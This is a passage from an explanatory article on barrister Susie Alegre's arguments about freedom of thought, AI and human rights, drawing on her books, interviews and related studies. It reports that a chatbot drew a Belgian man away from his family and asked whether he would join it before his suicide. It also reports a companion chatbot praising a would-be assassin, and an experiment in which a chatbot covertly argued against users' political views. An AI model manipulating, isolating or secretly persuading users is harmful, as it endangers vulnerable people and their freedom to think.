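In 2022, the only relevant judgment Alegre knew of was a 2019 decision by Spain's Constitutional Court, which struck down a law that let political parties collect data on voters' opinions. The court treated data protection partly as a safeguard for "ideological freedom", the Spanish constitution's equivalent of freedom of thought. This fits her idea of privacy as a gateway right, but the court did not hold that profiling voters is always a violation. Spain's ombudsman could bring the case directly,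 and Alegre acknowledges that freedom of thought is much harder to enforce where individuals have to pay for their own litigation. In a 2026 policy brief, *Freedom of Thought and AI*, her former employer ODIHR recommended stronger roles for independent institutions.

It is also unclear where the inner world, or forum internum, ends. O'Callaghan and Shiner (2021), in *The Right to Freedom of Thought in the European Convention on Human Rights*, accept that Article 9 protects the forum internum absolutely, but they treat the right as qualified once a person has manifested a thought. A company could argue that likes, searches and purchases are all outward acts. Alegre answers that people who like a post about kittens have not chosen to disclose the personality traits that an algorithm infers from the like. This is persuasive for hidden profiling, but people also routinely infer one another's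 feelings from outward signs, and few would say that this violates an absolute right.

Alegre has never offered a general line between influence and manipulation. When Park asked her for one, she said that it always depends on the facts and that looking for a "magical line" would be "a trap". She comes closest in the 2024 report, where she and Shull ask, among other things, whether a practice bypasses people's reason, whether it targets their known vulnerabilities, how long and how intensely it goes on, and whether people can realistically say no. These questions are sensible, but the report does not explain how much each one counts. A judge weighing them all would be doing something close to the balancing that an absolute right rules out, though at an earlier stage.

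Wesley Wark, a historian of intelligence and, like Alegre, a senior fellow at CIGI, raised a different difficulty in *Foreign Interference Online* (Wark 2024), a paper for her programme. He accepts her three elements but doubts that foreign disinformation often manipulates anyone. His example is from Canada's 2021 election, when Chinese diplomats and their proxies were reportedly instructed to tell Chinese-Canadian voters that the Conservatives would harm their children's education. Nobody knows whether they did so, or whether the message changed any minds. He suggests that such campaigns mostly add "noise", which makes it harder to think freely but is not itself manipulation.

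Alegre argues in both the 2022 brief and the 2024 report that an attempt can violate the right even if it fails. She points out that Europe banned subliminal advertising without proof that it worked. The witch-trial argument only partly supports her, because the witchfinder's mistake kills the woman, while an advertisement that nobody believes may leave its audience unchanged. Banning a dangerous technique before it succeeds is reasonable under the precautionary principle, but it is harder to show that every failed attempt has violated someone's absolute right. Wark's evidence, however, is about foreign governments, which usually know much less about their audience than a social-media company knows about its users.

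The last objection is that human-rights treaties bind states, while most of the technology Alegre worries about is in the hands of private companies. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, describes this problem in Canada in *Technology-Facilitated Mind Hacking* (2024), also written for the programme. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects freedom of thought only against the government. A TikTok user cannot sue the company under the Charter, and the courts cannot order Parliament to pass a law that would help. Even against the government, the protection is not formally absolute, because the Charter allows reasonable limits on every right. Laidlaw concludes that these freedoms are "empty" in Canada until legislators act.

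Alegre has argued since 2017 that states must protect people from companies as well as refrain from interfering themselves. Laidlaw agrees that international law requires this, but it is harder to say what an individual can do when a government ignores its duty. Laidlaw notes that British claimants are somewhat better off because the Human Rights Act binds the courts. Someone who already has a claim against a company, such as for breach of confidence, can ask the judge to take Convention rights into account. People without such a claim still have to wait for Parliament to act.

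## Writing on artificial intelligence, and her position in 2026

Alegre's second book, *Human Rights, Robot Wrongs*, which Atlantic Books brought out on 2 May 2024, extends governments' duty to protect people from companies well beyond freedom of thought. Late that year, in the *Pondering AI* podcast episode "Righting AI with Susie Alegre", she said that after *Freedom to Think* came out she realised how much technology was affecting every human right, not only the one she had been studying.

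Two things led Alegre to write about artificial intelligence. In early 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, people were saying that the world no longer needed novelists. She despaired less at the thought of being replaced than at how little the enthusiasts understood about why people write. Then a colleague in Belgium told her about a man who had taken his own life after six weeks of intense conversation with a chatbot.

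### The argument of the book

In her New Statesman review, *In defence of the new Luddism*, the barrister Marina Wheeler (2024) quotes the book's central message, that AI "needs to serve, rather than subvert, our humanity". Alegre starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, asking first what people need to live well and then how the technology affects those needs. She chose the Declaration for its breadth, since it covers health, education and the rights of artists as well as life, liberty and privacy. She admits that people can rarely enforce it directly in court, but many of the laws they can enforce grew out of it.

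House of Ethics' review *"Human Rights, Robot Wrongs" by Susie Alegre* lists killer robots, sex robots, care robots, robot justice and robot art among the subjects of the book's nine chapters. Alegre doubts that a machine can reliably weigh the military advantage of an attack against the harm to civilians, as the law requires, and she asks who would answer for a mass killing caused by a glitch. She describes lawyers who submitted precedents to courts that ChatGPT had invented. She also blames "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine over contrary evidence, for the Post Office's refusal, while prosecuting innocent sub-postmasters, to accept that its Horizon software was faulty. A later chapter covers the poorly paid workers in Kenya, Uganda and India who sort through descriptions of abuse and murder so that chatbots can recognise them.

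Her comments on care work show that she objects to some uses of machines and supports others. Japan has put a lot of money into care robots, but she said in Humanism Now's *Susie Alegre on the Algorithmic Assault on Human Rights* that many end up in a cupboard because staff have to look after the robots as well as the residents. Lifting people is dangerous, back-breaking work, so she would rather engineers built exoskeletons that help carers do it. The carer would still be there to talk to the person and reassure them.

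Some of the book's evidence is out of date. House of Ethics repeats the book's figure that AI tools get the law wrong 69 to 88 per cent of the time, but that range comes from tests of models available in 2023.

### A death in Belgium

The Belgian man was married with two young children and had acute anxiety about the climate. He came to believe that AI was the only answer to the crisis. According to Alegre, the chatbot gradually replaced his wife, his therapist and his other relationships. It told him that he seemed to love it more than he loved his wife, and asked whether he had thought of joining it. His widow told the Belgian media that he would still be alive without the chatbot.

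For Alegre, this case is about the right to life, which in international law can require a state to guard against suicide, and the right not to have one's thoughts manipulated. On *Policy Prompt*, CIGI's podcast, she compared it with the case of a young man who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow at Christmas 2021, planning to kill the Queen (*Siri, Tell Us About Human Rights and Robot Wrongs*). He had told his chatbot "girlfriend" that he was an assassin, and it had responded with admiration. A human girlfriend might have talked him out of it or called the police, and if she had encouraged him, she might have been prosecuted herself. Alegre accepts that it is debatable how much the chatbots contributed in both cases.

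She wants the law to hold the companies responsible, and the state too if it fails to control them. As a precedent, she cites a European Court of Human Rights judgment about a woman in Bucharest who suffered life-changing injuries when a pack of stray dogs attacked her. The dogs had no owner, but the Court held Romania responsible because the authorities knew that strays were dangerous and had not dealt with them. Alegre argues that no government can now claim to be unaware of the risks of AI. On Pondering AI, she said that legislators could ban the sale of companion chatbots (those designed to act as friends or partners), either to everyone or only to people under 18.

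The precedent supports a duty to act, but not necessarily a ban. A government can usually choose how to protect people, and might prefer age checks or a duty on companies to respond when a user mentions suicide. It could also argue that the danger from a pack of dogs is much easier to establish than a chatbot's part in a death.

Alegre uses dogs again to reject rights for robots. Her own dog is sentient, but if it injured someone in the park, she would be the one in court. She thinks talk of robot rights helps companies disown what they have made. The comparison with dogs works well for liability, but it does not settle whether a sentient machine would deserve any protection, since, as she points out, the law already protects animals from cruelty.

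### A book without its author

The other case is her own. While researching the book in early 2023, Alegre asked ChatGPT who she was, and it could find nothing about her. When she asked who had written *Freedom to Think*, it named an Australian biologist. It apologised when she questioned this, then offered more than 20 names, only one of them a woman's.

The right at stake is in Article 27 of the Universal Declaration, which protects authors' moral interests in their work, including credit, and their material interests, including payment. Alegre objects that AI companies train their models on writers' work without consent, payment or attribution, which she calls "intellectual asset-stripping". Copyright law already gives authors rights against this, but few can afford to sue a technology company. She points to the American screenwriters who won limits on the use of AI by going on strike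 in 2023.

Her experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The public version of ChatGPT at the time was trained on text that mostly ended in September 2021, seven months before *Freedom to Think* came out, so it was unlikely to identify her as the author. Its failure to name her also doesn't suggest that the company had copied the book. But the timing does not explain why almost all the names it suggested were men's, and that result supports her complaint that generative AI repeats old assumptions about who writes serious books.

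### Existing law before new regulators

Alegre's main advice to governments is to enforce the laws they have. Privacy, discrimination, employment, copyright and criminal law already apply to AI, and in Britain the Human Rights Act governs how public bodies use it. She told Pondering AI that the call for an international body and convention to manage AI's risks "absolutely is obfuscation". In her view, it implies that no law applies in the meantime and gives governments a reason to do nothing until they can agree on everything. She also doubts that countries could agree on an enforceable convention while international institutions are under such strain.

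She does support new laws to fill specific gaps. One of the book's examples is Noelle Martin, an Australian whose face appeared in pornographic deepfakes made without her consent. Australia made such abuse a crime, and Alegre thinks other countries can do the same without waiting for a general law on AI.

Voluntary ethics codes raise a similar problem, because a company can present its own code as a reason not to legislate. Alegre's position implies that a code can add to the law but not replace it. She calls human-rights law "black letter law", meaning established rules that courts apply, whereas a company that breaks its own code may not be accountable to anyone outside it. In the Pondering AI interview, however, she applies the charge of obfuscation to plans for a global regulator, not to ethics codes. She has also worked with people who write ethical guidance. According to her Garden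 Court Chambers profile, she advised the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the Equality and Human Rights Commission.

Her scepticism about a convention on AI is hard to reconcile with her 2022 proposal for a possible treaty on freedom of thought. The treaty would spell out an existing right, while the convention would manage a technology, but her practical doubts about reaching and enforcing an agreement apply to both.

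The harder problem for her approach is cost. In a later interview in The Breaker, *Freedom of thought is freedom from manipulation*, she says that "the real gap is access to justice", because people often cannot afford to bring a case even when the law is on their side. Enforcing existing law therefore requires governments to pay for regulators and legal aid, which may be no easier politically than passing a new statute.

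### Catastrophic risk

In the book, Alegre dismisses the "AI apocalypse" predicted by AI's "so-called Godfathers" and their "doom-monger friends", and argues that the real problem is how thoughtlessly people are adopting AI now. When Policy Prompt's hosts asked her about the passage, she said that hype makes AI seem magical and inevitable, and that talk of a distant disaster is "a bit of a sleight of hand" that suits companies while they put AI into everything without much scrutiny.

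Alegre's argument is about where people should direct their attention. She does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is or explain why people who fear one are wrong, and someone could share that fear and still agree with her about chatbots and copyright. Paul Samson, CIGI's president and one of the hosts, was also reluctant to group the companies with the "godfathers", because they hold very different positions.

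Alegre wants governments to treat autonomous weapons as an urgent problem, and she told Park that depending on AI for critical thinking could threaten people's "sheer ability to survive".

### Reviews

Wheeler found the book "eye-opening" and hoped Alegre would avoid the fate of the Luddites, the textile workers who destroyed machinery during the Industrial Revolution. In the book, Alegre defends the Luddites, saying that they were protesting against employers who used machines to cut wages and sell inferior cloth, and that they lost "not because they were wrong, but because they were crushed".

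The main scholarly criticism comes from Ahmed Qasem Hussein, a researcher at the Arab Center for Research and Policy Studies, who reviewed the book in the Arabic journal *Istishraf*. He considers it a valuable reference but says its focus on risks makes it somewhat unbalanced. He would have liked examples of AI helping to document human-rights violations, improve health care or support teaching.

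Goodreads reviews are a weaker source, but two of the reviewers have relevant expertise. J. Joseph, a health professional who researches the ethical use of AI, praised the chapter on labour and the environment but found the book "incredibly biased against technological development" and uncharitable to opposing arguments. Ilaria Fevola, a human-rights lawyer, thought it raised awareness but did not show individuals, companies or legislators what to do.

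In interviews, Alegre has answered the charge of bias, though not in reply to these reviewers. She says being for or against "AI" makes no sense because the word covers so many different things, and she sees promise in tools that detect cancer early or help to develop drugs. That is a reasonable defence of her views, but it does not give the book the balance Hussein found lacking. Fevola's criticism applies somewhat less than it did in 2024, because Alegre's proposals on companion chatbots and deepfakes are specific enough for a legislator to use.

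### Does relying on AI weaken thinking?

In March 2024, Alegre told Park that if people rely on generative AI, "we will literally forget how to think for ourselves". She based this on research into predictive text, which she said narrows people's vocabulary, and satellite navigation, which she said weakens their sense of direction. Later that year, she told Humanism Now about a study of students who did much better with generative AI but fell below their "original baseline" when they lost access to it.

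Her description fits an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, or with neither. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those with neither, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam taken without it. Pupils with the hint-giving version improved even more in practice and largely avoided the later loss.

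The experiment compared the pupils with other pupils rather than with their own earlier ability, so it shows that they learned less than the others but not that they forgot how to think. It also shows that the tool's design matters a great deal.

There is some evidence of skilled adults getting worse at their work after they start using AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without it, the share of examinations in which they found a growth fell from 28 to 22 per cent. The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain the fall, and the AI recognised images rather than generating text. In *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), David Leslie of the Alan Turing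 Institute warned Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that careless use of language models could cause "cognitive atrophy", though this was his expert opinion rather than a measured result.

Alegre is therefore right that people can lose skills by relying on AI, but the evidence does not support her more sweeping prediction. It is also unclear whether losing a skill would violate freedom of thought. A pupil who lets a chatbot do her homework has not had her thoughts exposed, manipulated or punished. The right to education would be a better basis for a complaint, unless her dependence also made her easier to manipulate, as Alegre fears.

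### Can AI manipulate opinion?

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) tested covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot secretly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

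Alegre began working on the subject because she feared that technology could quietly change people's politics. The first result is evidence against that fear, though it concerns only one chatbot and one policy. It does not refute her legal claim, which also covers attempts that fail. The second result shows that AI can change minds, but not that it manipulates them. People who know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them can argue back or stop listening, and changing one's mind after an open argument is normally a use of freedom of thought. On her theory, a court might have to condemn the secret chatbot that barely affected anyone and allow the open one that affected many. That would be consistent, since the law often punishes failed deceptions, but it means the size of an effect cannot show where influence becomes unlawful.

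The experiment also provides little evidence about the Belgian case. It measured average opinion on one policy, whereas Alegre is most worried about lonely or ill people who become attached to a chatbot over weeks of intimate conversation. The average effect could be small even if a few such people were seriously harmed.

### Interviews since 2025 and current posts

Companion chatbots have become more prominent in Alegre's recent work, and she has become more critical of them. In 2024, she told Park that there was no "magical line" between influence and manipulation. In the Breaker interview, which is undated but probably from 2025, she draws one, saying that anything that "purports to be a replacement for human interaction" is manipulative, whatever its output. She calls safety guardrails "a false flag" because she does not believe they can protect vulnerable users. Her new line is clearer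 than a test that depends on the facts, but it is very broad. It would cover a chatbot that a lonely person uses knowingly and finds helpful, and she does not explain why that person's choice should not matter.

Her other recent interviews are about the law. In *AI, ethics and human rights*, a video published by the International Bar Association on 13 October 2025, she stresses the Human Rights Act, accountability and impact assessments, in which an organisation examines a system's likely effects on people's rights. Doing this before using a system could partly make up for the cost of litigation, because nobody has to sue first. In *AI's blind spot*, a podcast the association released on 17 December 2025, she discusses why AI cannot solve all the problems of the criminal-justice system. This appears to be her latest dated interview on AI.

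Alegre is now an associate at Garden Court Chambers in London. She was still at Doughty Street Chambers in 2021, and her Garden Court profile does not give the date of her move. Some accounts date it to January 2024, which is plausible but unconfirmed. The earliest firm date is 2 May 2024, when Garden Court Chambers' *Dr Susie Alegre's new book 'Human Rights, Robot Wrongs'* (2024) described her as an associate tenant. Her profile was still on the chambers' website in September 2026.

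In August 2026, her contributor page at Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, listed both the Garden Court post and her senior fellowship at CIGI. Older profiles still list her at Doughty Street, including the one in Counsel and, as of September 2026, her page at her publisher, Atlantic Books.
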